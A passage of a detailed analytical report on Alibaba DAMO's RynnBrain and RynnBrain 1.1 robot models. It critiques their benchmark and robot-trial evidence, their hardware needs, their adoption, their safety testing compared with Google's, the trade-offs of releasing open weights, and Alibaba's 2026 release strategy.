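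This doesn't quite fit Dang and colleagues' explanation, which is that DAMO's extensive training on pointing gave RynnBrain-VLA better localisation accuracy than the Qwen3-VL version. The Qwen3-VL version made no mistakes in finding the object, so the training can't have helped there. It may have helped the gripper close on a better part of the object, but Dang and colleagues measured that only through the pickups themselves, and the difference in pickups could be chance.

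π0.5's 13 wrong choices are weak evidence that it can't tell bread from a bowl. Dang and colleagues attribute them to its limited ability to match details of text and picture, but the instructions mark the target with DAMO's coordinates, which a policy has to be able to read before it can choose correctly. Qwen3-VL already used the same 0 to 1000 scale, whereas π0.5 had to learn DAMO's notation from a modest set of arm recordings. The mistakes are still a handicap in a system whose planner gives targets as coordinates.

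The arm trials still have a better design than the planning trials, because the Qwen3-VL version differs from RynnBrain-VLA only in its starting point. DAMO kept this comparison for the different robots in *RynnBrain 1.1*. The February trials tested only picking up objects, although the training recordings also included placing them. Dang and colleagues also don't say whether the bread and bowls were among the three objects in those recordings, so the trials may not have tested any unfamiliar objects.

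### Planner and arm together

In its launch statement, Alibaba Cloud wrote that RynnBrain can "execute complex real-world tasks". The third test in the report, in which RynnBrain-Plan gives the instructions and RynnBrain-VLA carries them out on a Franka arm, bears most directly on this claim. Dang and colleagues show an example and call the performance robust, but they don't report the success rate, task progress or number of attempts.

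They also tried a rival system in which Gemini wrote plans in words only and π0.5 carried them out. It often grasped or placed the wrong thing when several objects were identical or the placement had to be exact. They say this clearly demonstrates the value of putting coordinates in the plan. But this setup changed the planner, the policy and the form of the instructions at once. π0.5 had gone to the wrong object in 13 of 30 attempts even with coordinates, so it alone could have caused many of the errors. Running RynnBrain-Plan and RynnBrain-VLA without the coordinates would have been a cleaner test.

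The separate results allow a rough estimate of how the combined system might perform. The easy table has five objects to clear (two forks, two pens and a plate) if the pen holder stays where it is. If the planner makes no mistakes, every placement works, and the arm picks up each object at the 77 per cent success rate from its own trials, the chance of clearing all five is 0.77 to the fifth power, or about 27 per cent. Allowing a second attempt at each object raises the chance per object to about 95 per cent and the chance of clearing the table to about 76 per cent. Forks and pens are probably harder to grip than bread, so both estimates for the whole table may be too high.

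The large difference between them makes it important for the system to detect failed grasps. The planner's dialogue records the instructions it has given, so an instruction to pick up a fork stays in the text even if the fork slips out of the gripper. The planner would have to identify from the new picture that the fork is still on the table, and rely on the picture over its own record. This should almost never have been necessary when a person held the gripper.

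## RynnBrain 1.1 and its trials on three robots

In February's arm trials, the policy built on RynnBrain did a little better than the one built on Qwen3-VL, but thirty attempts were too few to rule out luck. RynnBrain 1.1 was released on 16 July 2026, according to Alibaba DAMO Academy's model card. DAMO repeated the trials with the new model, giving the policies longer tasks and twice as many attempts.

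The new models start from Qwen3.5 instead of Qwen3-VL and come in three sizes: 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 10 billion active parameters. The loss, the 0 to 1000 coordinates and much of the training data carry over from the February release. DAMO also added 3D boxes and contact points as answer types, to bring the models' output closer to what a robot arm needs.

### Boxes measured in metres

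A point in a picture doesn't show how far away an object is, so DAMO trained the 2B and 9B models to describe the object with a 3D box, using nine numbers. Three give the position of the box's centre relative to the camera, three its dimensions, and three its rotation angles. DAMO converts the lengths, in metres, and the angles, in radians, to whole numbers within a fixed range so that it can still train the models with the usual loss for text.

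The model receives a single image, so it has to estimate distance from apparent size. It also receives the camera's intrinsics, such as the focal length, which relate pixels to angles. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a mug looks 100 pixels wide, the mug is 1,000 × 0.08 / 100 = 0.8 metres away if it is really 8 centimetres wide, but 1 metre away if it is 10 centimetres wide. The accuracy of the distance therefore depends as much on the model's estimate of the mug's real size as on how well it measures the mug in the image.

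DAMO used about 2.8 million pictures to teach the model this. About a million come from WildDet3D, a collection in which software estimated 3D boxes from ordinary 2D labels. The rest are computer-generated views of only 928 objects, but their boxes are exact.

On SUN RGB-D, a test using indoor photographs, the 9B model scored 41.1 and the 2B model 34.3. The *RynnBrain 1.1* report gives 32.5 for Google's general model Gemini 2.0 Pro and 48.3 for Gemini Robotics-ER. The test is lenient, since a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 15 per cent of their combined volume. A box of exactly the right size and angle can be off by almost three quarters of the object's length and still pass. That may be accurate enough for a sofa, but a gripper that is off by 7 centimetres would fail to grasp a 10-centimetre mug.

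On a second test, WildDet3D-Bench, the 9B model scored 23.4, slightly ahead of a specialised detector at 22.6. The benchmark comes from the same project as a large part of the training images. DAMO's discussion of the 3D results also omits plain Qwen3.5, although Qwen's published scores for its own models include SUN RGB-D, so it is unclear how much of this ability DAMO added.

### A point and an angle instead of a rectangle

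The February models' grasp rectangles scored badly, and DAMO now blames the format, because most objects have no single correct rectangle and because the four corners take eight numbers that must be consistent to form a rectangle. A model that writes those numbers one after another can easily produce a lopsided shape.

All three new models instead output a contact point (the centre of the grasp in the picture) and the angle of a line between the gripper's two fingers. For a pen lying left to right, the fingers have to close across it, so the output might be the point (430, 610) and 90 degrees (invented numbers). The policy still has to determine the depth, the direction of approach, how wide to open the gripper and how to avoid nearby objects.

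DAMO assembled 2.6 million training samples from five grasping datasets. Many of the labels came from simulators, which store a grasp as a position in 3D space without a picture. DAMO's software rendered the pictures and kept only views that showed the whole object and the grasp, so that the model wouldn't have to learn grasps on handles it couldn't see.

DAMO reports no score for contact points, arguing that no standard measure exists and that distance from one labelled point would penalise other points that work just as well. It instead shows example pictures in which the model chooses a mug's handle and changes its answer when the mug is upside down. The developers picked these examples, so the pictures can't show how often the model is wrong. DAMO had several robots available and could have run a simpler test without a standard measure, by closing a gripper at each predicted point and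 counting the objects it lifted.

### Gains and losses on the benchmarks

| Test | RynnBrain-8B | RynnBrain 1.1-9B | RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 48.8 |
| MMSI | 39.6 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 9.2 | 49.2 |
| MindCube | 56.6 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 30.8 | 70.8 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 47.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 70.5 |
| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 53.0 |
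| EmbSpatial | 80.4 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 67.2 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| RynnBrain-Object | 71.2 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| RynnBrain-Spatial | 59.9 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| RynnBrain-Grounding | 81.6 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 66.6 | 62.1 |
| RynnBrain-Area | 56.2 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 41.9 | 61.5 |
| RynnBrain-Affordance | 90.4 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| RynnBrain-Trajectory | 64.5 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 62.8 | 72.0 |

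The 9B beats February's 8B on 12 of these 13 tests. Its largest gain by far is 30 points on MindCube, where several other specially trained models have reached similar scores. *SpatialMind* (2026), a paper on a competing spatial model, lists GeoThinker at 90.4. GeoThinker is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored only 36.0 in DAMO's February table. MindCube scores evidently rise sharply with the right training data, so the 9B's gain may be a poor guide to its performance on other tasks.

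The loss is on RoboSpatial, where the 9B got worse at yes-or-no questions about how objects are arranged (80.0 to 68.0), though better at marking free space (60.1 to 69.7). The new 2B also fell on EmbSpatial, from 79.6 to 73.9. DAMO gives the 2B an overall RoboSpatial score of 62.1, which is higher than its scores on both parts (59.6 and 60.4), so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

DAMO also dropped eight of February's 20 embodied tests. One was QAEgo4D, which tests recall of past events and on which the earlier 8B and 30B models did no better than the models they started from. Another was EgoTextVQA, on which both did worse. So the July scores don't show whether DAMO fixed either problem.

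Among the models DAMO compared, the 122B leads on VSI-Bench, MMSI and RefSpatial-Bench. The one test where DAMO's training shows no benefit at this size is ERQA, Google's test of reasoning for robots and the broadest reasoning test in the table. There the 122B is 16 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and 8 points, or about 31 questions, behind Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the model it came from. DAMO seems to have copied the latter's score from Qwen, which may have let its model reason at length before answering, so the training did not necessarily cause the whole drop.

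The lead on MMSI was short-lived. In October, *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) listed Gemini 3.8 Flash at 60.0 and GPT-6 at 71.0, compared with 52.0 for the 122B.

The 9B's results are more mixed in an outside comparison. The carmaker Li Auto, which is developing its own robot model, reports scores on 26 tests in *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026). Seven of the tests also appear in DAMO's table with identical scores, so Li Auto probably copied those scores. RynnBrain 1.1-9B averages 62.1 across all 26 tests, about the same as PhysBrain 1.5 (62.7) and well below Li Auto's larger model (70.9). On the other 19 tests, RynnBrain has the best score on three and ties for the best on one.

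Its pointing results there are weak. It scores 20.3 on VABench-Point, where PhysBrain 1.5 scores 65.2, and 33.0 on RoboBench-Affordance, though it scores 90.7 on DAMO's own affordance test. The tests score answers differently, and Li Auto may have used a format that RynnBrain handles poorly. Still, anyone planning to use the model's points with their own instructions should test them first.

### Does a larger model need DAMO's training?

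DAMO presents the three sizes as a study of scaling, meaning how ability changes as a model grows. It reports that on what it calls reasoning-intensive tasks, RynnBrain 1.1 improves by 38.6 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, while plain Qwen3.5 gets 39.2 per cent worse. DAMO concludes that training on robot-related material determines "whether scaling helps or hurts".

The percentages match the average of just two tests, MMSI and MindCube. The table shows these averages and those calculated for Qwen3.5-9B from other laboratories' scores.

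| Average of MMSI and MindCube | 2B | 9B | 122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain 1.1 | 51.1 | 67.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5, DAMO's figures | 32.9 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5, outside figures | – | 39.9 to 43.2 | – |

The Qwen3.5 scores on MMSI are hard to believe. DAMO reports 13.4 for Qwen3.5-9B and 9.2 for the 122B. MMSI consists of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each (*OpenVLHarness*, 2026), so random guessing would score about 25, give or take 1 or 2 points. A model that ignored the picture should also score near 25, so DAMO's suggestion that larger models do this, relying too much on what they know from language, seems unlikely to explain the low scores. A score of 9 more likely means that the scoring software couldn't find an answer in much of the output, perhaps because the model reached a length limit while still writing out its reasoning.

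Other laboratories got much higher scores from Qwen3.5 9B. Gong and colleagues report 36.5 on MMSI. On MindCube, where DAMO reports 33.1, *SpatialMind* reports 43.3, and *S-Mind* (2026) reports 49.9 on a smaller version, MindCube-Tiny. With these figures, Qwen3.5 improves from 2B to 9B, and RynnBrain's lead at 9B shrinks from 44 points to about 25.

None of these papers re-tested the 122B. The closest result is from *Spatial Harness* (2026), where Qwen3.5-27B scored between 36.7 and 39.5 on MMSI, though with extra software tools. A score of only 9.2 would be odd for a model more than four times that size. DAMO nevertheless used the 13.4 again in November in *RynnUnify* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which presented the academy's next robot model.

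DAMO similarly says that the largest Qwen3.5 is worse at locating things than the smallest RynnBrain 1.1. That is true on average because of DAMO's own tests, which use its frame notation. On RefSpatial-Bench, the large Qwen model beats the 2B RynnBrain by 69.3 to 58.5, and on RoboSpatial's pointing questions they are nearly level (59.8 and 59.6). The comparison between sizes is also less controlled than DAMO suggests, because the 122B model had none of the 3D training.

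DAMO's training raises scores on spatial tests at every model size, and larger RynnBrain models generally do better than smaller ones. The evidence doesn't show that general models get worse at spatial reasoning as they grow.

### One action format for three robots

February's RynnBrain-VLA controlled one type of arm. The July version runs on three robots with very different bodies: the Unitree G1 humanoid, the two-armed Astribot S1, and a pair of Tianji arms with Wuji hands, each with 20 controllable joints. A policy normally outputs a fixed-length list of numbers, one for each thing the robot can move, so recordings from one robot don't fit a policy made for another.

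DAMO's solution is a list of 81 numbers with room for every part:

| Part | Numbers | Used by the Astribot S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm joints | 14 | Yes |
| Position and direction of the arms' ends | 18 | No |
| Grippers | 2 | Yes |
| Hands with fingers | 40 | No |
| Torso | 4 | Yes |
| Head | 3 | Yes |

The Astribot uses 23 of the 81. During training, a mask tells the software to ignore the other 58. For a single step of movement, the loss amounts to:

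$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{81} m_j\,(\hat{v}_j - v_j)^2$$

Here $\hat{v}_j$ is the network's prediction for number $j$, $v_j$ is the correct value, and $m_j$ is 1 if the robot has that part and 0 if it doesn't. The Astribot has no fingers, so the network's predictions for fingers add nothing to its loss.

This lets DAMO mix recordings from different robots in one round of training. Recordings from both the Astribot and the Tianji arms train the 14 arm numbers, while only Astribot recordings train the gripper numbers. The Unitree G1 uses 14 of the hand numbers, but a separate controller called SONIC moves its body, and the policy sends that controller 64 more numbers that are not on the shared list. The G1 and the Astribot therefore have no action numbers in common, and recordings from one can improve control of the other only through the rest of the network.

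The policy predicts chunks of 32 steps. To avoid late reactions and jerks between chunks, DAMO uses Real-Time Chunking, in which the policy starts on a new chunk every five steps while the robot is still moving. The software steers the new chunk to agree closely with the part of the old one that the robot will carry out while the policy computes the new one. It requires less agreement for later steps and none for the last ones, so the policy can change the planned movement if, say, the bottle has moved.

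### Sixty attempts for each policy

The main trials had three tasks. In one, the Astribot poured petals out of a container and had to watch until the container was empty. In another, it lined up a bottle with a glass, poured wine and put the glass on the table. In the third, the Tianji arms and Wuji hands picked up spatulas. DAMO made 20 attempts per task, with objects in random starting positions, and counted an attempt as a success only if the robot completed every sub-task.

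One rival policy started from a Qwen model and had the same recordings, training recipe and chunk length as RynnBrain-VLA. The others were π0.5, as in February, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, another ready-made vision-language-action model. The table converts DAMO's percentages to numbers of successes:

| Policy | Petals (of 20) | Wine (of 20) | Spatulas (of 20) | Total (of 60) | Success (%) | Sub-tasks completed (%) |
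|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | 13 | 13 | 10 | 36 | 60.0 | 68.3 |
| π0.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 39 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 44 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| RynnBrain-VLA, one policy per task | 17 | 16 | 19 | 52 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained jointly | 17 | 19 | 19 | 55 | 91.7 | 94.1 |

Fisher's exact test, as used above for the February trials, gives the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if two policies were equally good:

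| RynnBrain-VLA (52 successes) against | Gap in successes | Chance if equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | 16 | 0.2% |
| π0.5 | 13 | 1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 8 | 11% |
| Jointly trained version | 3 fewer | 56% |

The lead over the Qwen-based policy is the most important result because the two policies are meant to differ only in their starting model. It is much stronger evidence than February's 23 successes to 18. However, more than half of the lead comes from the spatula task, the only one where the lead is clear by itself (19 to 10). On the two Astribot tasks together, RynnBrain-VLA leads by 33 to 26, and a gap that large would appear by luck about 13 per cent of the time. The benefit may be greatest for hands with many joints, or the Qwen-based policy may have had one bad training run. Repeated attempts with the same policy can't rule out a bad training run, and DAMO doesn't report training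 any of the policies more than once.

RynnBrain-VLA also beats π0.5 fairly convincingly, but its lead over GR00T could be chance. It also led GR00T in a further test, in which the Unitree G1 had to pull a chair, but that lead could be chance too. RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts and GR00T in 75 per cent, or 18 and 15 successes if DAMO made its usual 20 attempts with each.

DAMO writes that joint training on several tasks and robots improves success. But all three extra successes came from pouring wine, so it is safer to conclude only that joint training did no visible harm. That is still useful, because a developer can maintain one policy instead of three.

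DAMO's staff ran all the trials and didn't state in the report whether the people judging success knew which policy was in control. DAMO also chose the tasks and fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations of them, but didn't give the number of demonstrations. The success rates therefore measure performance on practised tasks with new object positions, not on tasks RynnBrain-VLA had never seen.

The trials also didn't use the setup described earlier, in which a planner sends the policy one marked step at a time. The July prompt printed in the report contains the whole request to pour the wine and put down the glass, three camera pictures and the robot's state, but no coordinates from a planner. The results therefore support RynnBrain as a starting point for training a policy, but they don't test how well it tells another model what to do.

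Success rates also depend heavily on the tasks chosen. In November, Zhu and colleagues reported that RynnUnify, which DAMO built on Nvidia's Cosmos 3, averaged a 46.7 per cent success rate over three tasks on an Astribot S1. The tasks required the robot to turn its body, handle objects precisely and remember earlier steps.

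## Running the released models and the evidence on safety

People outside DAMO cannot repeat the robot trials exactly without the weights of RynnBrain-VLA, but they can check much more of what DAMO reported about the base models.

### What an outsider can run

The models run on standard software. Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain 8B*, the card for the February 8B model, has a short example for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. It also has commands for vLLM and SGLang, which keep a model loaded and answer requests from other machines. The card lists eight notebooks, which mix explanations with runnable code, on understanding a scene and locating things in it. The July card also lists eight, with notebooks on contact points and 3D boxes replacing those on text reading and grasp rectangles.

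A laboratory can also re-run DAMO's benchmarks on the released weights, using the prompts and settings that Dang and colleagues published. However, GPT-4o marks two of RynnBrain-Bench's four parts. If OpenAI changes or withdraws that model, new scores for those parts will not be comparable with the old ones.

Retraining the models from scratch would be much harder, because DAMO collected some of the video and the planning dialogues itself and prepared part of the data with two in-house models that Dang and colleagues do not name. On 23 July, the Hugging Face page for *RynnBrain 1.1* linked to three models and no datasets, although DAMO may have published data elsewhere.

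The missing planning dialogues are probably the easiest part to replace. DAMO used only 100 demonstrations per task, and the report includes the prompt, so another laboratory could record its own. This would test the method rather than DAMO's exact result.

### Memory and computing power

DAMO distributes the weights in a format that takes two bytes per parameter. A model therefore needs about 2 gigabytes (GB) of memory for every billion parameters:

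| Model | Weights at two bytes per parameter | Weights at half a byte | Calculations per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | 4 GB | 1 GB | 4 |
| RynnBrain-8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | 16 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | 60 GB | 15 GB | 6 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B | 244 GB | 61 GB | 20 |

The last column assumes one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. The memory figures leave out the video frames, the conversation and the network's intermediate results, which also need memory. They are also based on the rounded parameter counts in the model names. Hugging Face counts 9 billion parameters in the 8B model, according to Dang and colleagues' model card, so its weights take about 18 GB.

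That still fits on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. *RynnBrain 1.1* reports that in the July trials the policy ran on a workstation with a single RTX 4090, connected directly to the robot. The 30B model would need a data-centre processor with 80 GB, or several smaller cards.

The 30B model does less than half as much arithmetic per token as the 8B but takes up almost four times the memory. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router sends each token to only a few experts. The roughly 900 tokens of a single 1280 by 720 picture are likely to use most of the experts together, so the software has to keep every expert in memory.

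A developer could store the experts in the computer's ordinary memory and copy them to the graphics card as they are used for each token. But 3 billion active parameters take up 6 GB. Copying them all over a connection that carries 25 GB per second would take about a quarter of a second per token, or 12 seconds for a 50-token instruction. That delay could be acceptable for some planners, since they run only once per step, but it would be far too long for controlling an arm.

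Compression is the more practical solution. *RynnBrain 2B GGUF*, from the volunteer mradermacher, offers the 2B model in versions that use 2 to 16 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter less precisely can make the answers worse, and DAMO's reports include no scores for compressed models. A developer should check that a compressed model's points still land on the right objects before connecting it to a robot.

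### Downloads and outside use

Hugging Face shows how often users downloaded a model in the past month. Copies of the pages from 2026 give these figures:

| Date | Model | Downloads in the past month | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | RynnBrain-8B | 855 | Dang and colleagues |
| 12 March | Compressed RynnBrain-2B | 756 | mradermacher |
| 15 March | RynnBrain-2B | 1,596 | Dang and colleagues |
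| 23 May | RynnBrain-8B | 2,098 | Alibaba DAMO Academy |
| 17 July | RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 32 | Alibaba DAMO Academy |

The July figure is almost no evidence of demand, because it dates from the day after the release. The 8B model's rise is also smaller than it looks, because on 27 February the model had been public for only 25 days by the model card's release date, or 18 by GitHub's. It had therefore averaged between 34 and 48 downloads a day, compared with about 70 a day in the month before 23 May.

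These numbers are modest and a poor measure of how many people use the models. An automated test that fetches the files every night adds to the count, while a company can download a model once and install it on a hundred robots. The figures also leave out ModelScope, which may matter more in China. By 27 May, 768 GitHub users had starred the project, according to SourcePulse's *RynnBrain by alibaba-damo-academy*, but starring only bookmarks a project and doesn't show that someone has used it.

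At least one company sells access to the model. Featherless' *RynnBrain 8B* (2026) lists prices of $0.727 for input and $5.405 for output, presumably per million tokens. At those rates, a question about one 900-token picture with a 60-token answer would cost about a tenth of a cent. On 4 September the page marked the model "Cold", which usually means that it isn't loaded and the first user has to wait for it to load. This suggests that few customers were using it then.

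Other documented uses are in research. XPENG's robotics researchers ran RynnBrain-Nav in a simulator, and several developers of competing models have used RynnBrain as a baseline. None of these shows RynnBrain working in a customer's robot.

### How a wrong point becomes a wrong movement

Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug 0.8 metres from its camera. The handle is at (470, 600), but RynnBrain outputs (500, 600). In a frame 1280 pixels wide, this 30-unit error is about 38 pixels. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the point is 38/1,000 × 0.8 = 0.03 metres too far to the right at the mug's distance.

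A three-centimetre error might only make the gripper miss. But if the wrong point falls just outside the mug's outline, on a wall 1.4 metres from the camera, a controller that looks up the distance in a depth image will read 1.4 metres instead of 0.8 and send the gripper 60 centimetres too far. The gripper may push the mug off the table on the way.

RynnBrain-VLA doesn't make this calculation explicitly. It receives the point as text and has learned from recordings how to move, so the result of a wrong point is harder to predict. In either case, the part of the system that controls the arm can limit the damage:

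| Check in the controller | What it would do here |
|---|---|
| Allowed area | Reject a target beyond the table's edge |
| Agreement with the object's box | Notice that the point's depth differs by 60 centimetres from most of the box |
| Collision check | Reject a path that goes through the mug |
| Force limit | Stop the arm when it meets unexpected resistance |
| Separate sensor for people | Slow or stop the arm if someone reaches for the mug |

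*RynnBrain 1.1* leaves checks for collisions and the robot's physical limits to the downstream policy. This is reasonable, since the same planner may be used with both light and heavy arms. But a developer who downloads only RynnBrain gets none of these checks.

The stop for a nearby person shouldn't depend on the policy. DAMO's July software starts a new prediction every five steps and keeps following the old one while it computes. At 30 steps per second, if a prediction takes a tenth of a second, the arm follows old instructions for about eight steps, or 0.27 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 13 centimetres in that time. DAMO also runs a faster loop that sends commands to the robot 200 times per second. A check there could react within 5 milliseconds of a sensor's warning, after the arm has moved 2.5 millimetres, though the arm would still need time to brake. The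 report describes no limits on speed, force or distance to people in either loop, although the robots' own controllers may have them.

Such checks can't catch every dangerous mistake. If the planner marks a bottle of bleach instead of water, the arm can pick up the bleach and pour it without hitting anything or exceeding any force limit. The planner, or another model that monitors it, has to detect that the action itself is dangerous.

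### What DAMO and Google tested

DAMO has published no evidence that RynnBrain models refuse dangerous instructions, notice hazards or stop when a person comes near. Its two reports measure correct answers, the accuracy of points, and completed tasks. The cards for RynnBrain-8B and RynnBrain 1.1-9B have no section on safety or limitations. None of the ACE-Brain Team's 17 new scores for RynnBrain-8B comes from a test of these abilities, though several concern driving decisions.

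The models may still refuse some harmful requests because of Qwen's training, but DAMO didn't check whether they do after training on nearly 20 million more samples. Refusing openly harmful requests also wouldn't be enough to ensure safety. "Put the bowl in the microwave" sounds harmless, but it's dangerous if the bowl is metal, and a model can recognize that only from the image.

The output formats also give the models few ways to respond cautiously. DAMO's planning prompt requires a single sentence with a frame number and coordinates, so a model that follows it strictly can't reply that it should wait because a child is reaching across the table. RynnBrain-Nav has a stop command, but it ends the route, and there is no command for letting someone pass and then continuing. A developer could add both options, but the models would need training and testing with them.

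Success rates in robot trials are a poor substitute for safety tests. In July, the jointly trained policy failed in 5 of 60 attempts, and *RynnBrain 1.1* doesn't explain what went wrong. A robot that stops while holding the bottle and one that smashes the glass both count as failures. Even if all 60 attempts had been free of accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate below one in a thousand, DAMO would need about 3,000 attempts without an accident.

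Google has published more about safety. Its 2025 *Gemini Robotics* report introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark of pictures and written situations, some based on hospital records of real injuries. The model judges whether an action is safe or desirable, and its score is the share of its judgements that match people's. Telling the model to swap good and bad lowered the scores, but additional training and a written set of rules reduced the drop. For Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google extended the benchmark with videos and limits on what a particular robot may do, and found that the model did better when it reasoned before answering.

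In Google's launch article, Byrne and Xia also wrote that ER 1.5 had improved at refusing plans that break a stated physical limit, such as the weight a robot can lift. They warned that these safeguards do not replace safety engineering for the whole robot.

Google designed the test and ran it on its own model, and a model that identifies a hazard when asked about it may still overlook it while planning a task. The results therefore don't prove that ER 1.5 is safe in a real kitchen. But they give a developer choosing between the two models some evidence of how well ER 1.5 identifies hazards, and DAMO provides none for RynnBrain.

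### Open weights in a robot

Because the weights are public, outside researchers can fill this gap without DAMO's permission. They could run ASIMOV on RynnBrain, or test RynnBrain-Plan on pairs of scenes that differ only in a hazard and count how often the plan changes. Researchers at XPENG have already confirmed a less dangerous weakness, which is that RynnBrain-Nav often passes near its goal without stopping there.

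Outsiders can also fix the flaws they find. RynnBrain-Plan learned its dialogue format from a few hundred examples, so a similar number might teach it to wait when a hand is in the way, though learning to recognise unfamiliar hazards would probably take far more. A robot maker can then keep the tested version for years and run it without sending pictures of a customer's home over the internet. Google, by contrast, decides when to replace or withdraw a model that runs on its servers.

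That control is also the main argument for keeping a robot model on the developer's own servers. Google can block a customer, add a filter for everyone at once or retire a version that proves dangerous. DAMO can do none of this once someone has downloaded the files. If it published a safer version, mradermacher's compressed copies and any robots already running the old one would stay the same until their owners updated them. A user can also train away any refusals, and the Apache licence doesn't restrict what the robot is used for.

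How much danger the release added depends on what people could do without it. Qwen3-VL was already open and could already mark objects in a picture, so withholding RynnBrain would have denied a malicious user only some accuracy. DAMO did withhold RynnBrain-VLA, so anyone who wants to move an arm has to supply another controller. The more likely harm is an accident caused by a developer who trusts the planner too much. A published list of known failures would help that developer more than restricted access would, and DAMO could still add one to the model cards.

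## Alibaba's robotics strategy and its competitors in 2026

DAMO's technical reports explain how RynnBrain works but contain little about why Alibaba wants robot models. The sources for Alibaba's motives are company statements and news articles. These are good evidence of what a company released, when, and what it hoped to achieve, but poor evidence that a model beats its rivals or that anyone uses it, because journalists covering a launch usually have no source for either claim except the company.

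### The February releases

Alibaba announced RynnBrain during a rush of Chinese AI releases, a week before Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026. Most of the dates below come from a Reuters article in The Express Tribune, *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026). The dates for Doubao, Ling and Qwen3.5 come from ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse*.

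| February | Maker | Release | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alibaba's DAMO Academy | RynnBrain | Robot model |
| 10 | Dexmal | DM0 | Robot model |
| 10 | Tencent | HY-1.8B-2Bit | Compressed model for phones |
| 11 | Zhipu | GLM-5 | Coding and long tasks |
| 11 | MiniMax | M2.5 | Language model |
| 11 | iFlytek | Spark X2 | Language model |
| 11 | NetEase Youdao | LobsterAI | Desktop assistant |
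| 12 | ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 | Video generator |
| 13 | ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Lite | Picture generator |
| 13 | ByteDance | Doubao-Seed-2.0 | Chat and agents |
| 16 | Ant Group | Ling-2.5-1T | Language model |
| 16 | Alibaba's Qwen team | Qwen3.5 | Vision-language model |

Asia Society's *China 5* dates Seedance's release to 7 February and Euronews (2026) dates it to 14 February, so ByteDance may have opened it to users in stages.

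Only two of the twelve are robot models. Reuters listed DM0, from the start-up Dexmal, but not RynnBrain, though both came out on the same day. Other robot models had come out before the holiday rush. According to a summary labelled "AI generated" on Caixin's page, Galaxea AI released G0 Plus on 5 January and Spirit AI released its open Spirit-v1.5 on 10 January.

Reuters linked the timing of the releases to DeepSeek, a start-up whose R1 and V3 models had surprised the industry a year earlier. With DeepSeek's V4 expected soon, its rivals wanted to attract attention first, or at least not be caught off guard again. Asia Society adds that the holiday is a commercial opportunity, because hundreds of millions of people spend it on their phones and may settle on an AI app. Semafor's *China’s consumer AI ambitions on display* (2026) also links the releases to holiday promotions. Alibaba alone spent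 3 billion yuan (about $400 million) in a week on coupons for shopping through its Qwen app, according to The Express Tribune.

These reasons fit chatbots much better than RynnBrain, because people can't use RynnBrain from a phone over the holidays. Robots did get some of the attention, since four Chinese robot makers had partnerships with the televised New Year gala. But none of these articles explains why DAMO chose 10 February, and the models may just have been ready that day.

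The last item in the table, the release of Qwen3.5, is probably the most important for RynnBrain. The Qwen team replaced Qwen3-VL with Qwen3.5 six days after DAMO announced RynnBrain, which was trained from Qwen3-VL. DAMO then used Qwen3.5 for RynnBrain 1.1.

### What Alibaba said it wanted

Liu's English-language statement for Alibaba explains what RynnBrain can do and where to download it. It mentions no business aim, target market or reason for making the models open.

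A Bloomberg article published in The Star, *Alibaba pushes into robotics AI with open-source ‘RynnBrain’* (2026), presented the release as a challenge to Google and Nvidia, and as part of a contest between China and the United States in a field Beijing prioritizes. Bloomberg suggested that open release could lead developers around the world to improve the technology and so weaken the West's lead. This is a reasonable guess about the effect, but Bloomberg did not say it was Alibaba's aim.

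Bloomberg also wrote that open robot models had until then come mainly from universities such as Stanford and Berkeley. This was out of date, because DAMO's February comparison included open models from Nvidia and Xiaomi.

Adina Yakefu, a researcher at Hugging Face, praised RynnBrain's ability to remember when and where things happened and to carry on with a task, according to Hwang's summary of CNBC's coverage in the Korean outlet Digital Today. DAMO made the same claim at launch but has published no trial in which a robot was interrupted during a task.

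Alibaba was more open about its aims in June, when its Qwen team released its own robot models. The press release, reposted by Mid-East.Info as *Entering the Physical AI Era*, describes a shift from chatbots to agents that handle complex tasks in the digital and physical worlds. Alibaba plans to build the robot models into a wider set of "physical agents". The first testers were robotics companies that already buy computing from Alibaba Cloud. This suggests that Alibaba has a simpler commercial motive, which it does not state, of renting servers to companies whose robots run its models.

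According to Euronews, Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about €51 billion) over three years on AI and cloud services. That figure has no separate amount for robotics, so it is a poor measure of how important robots are to the company.

### The Qwen team's robot models

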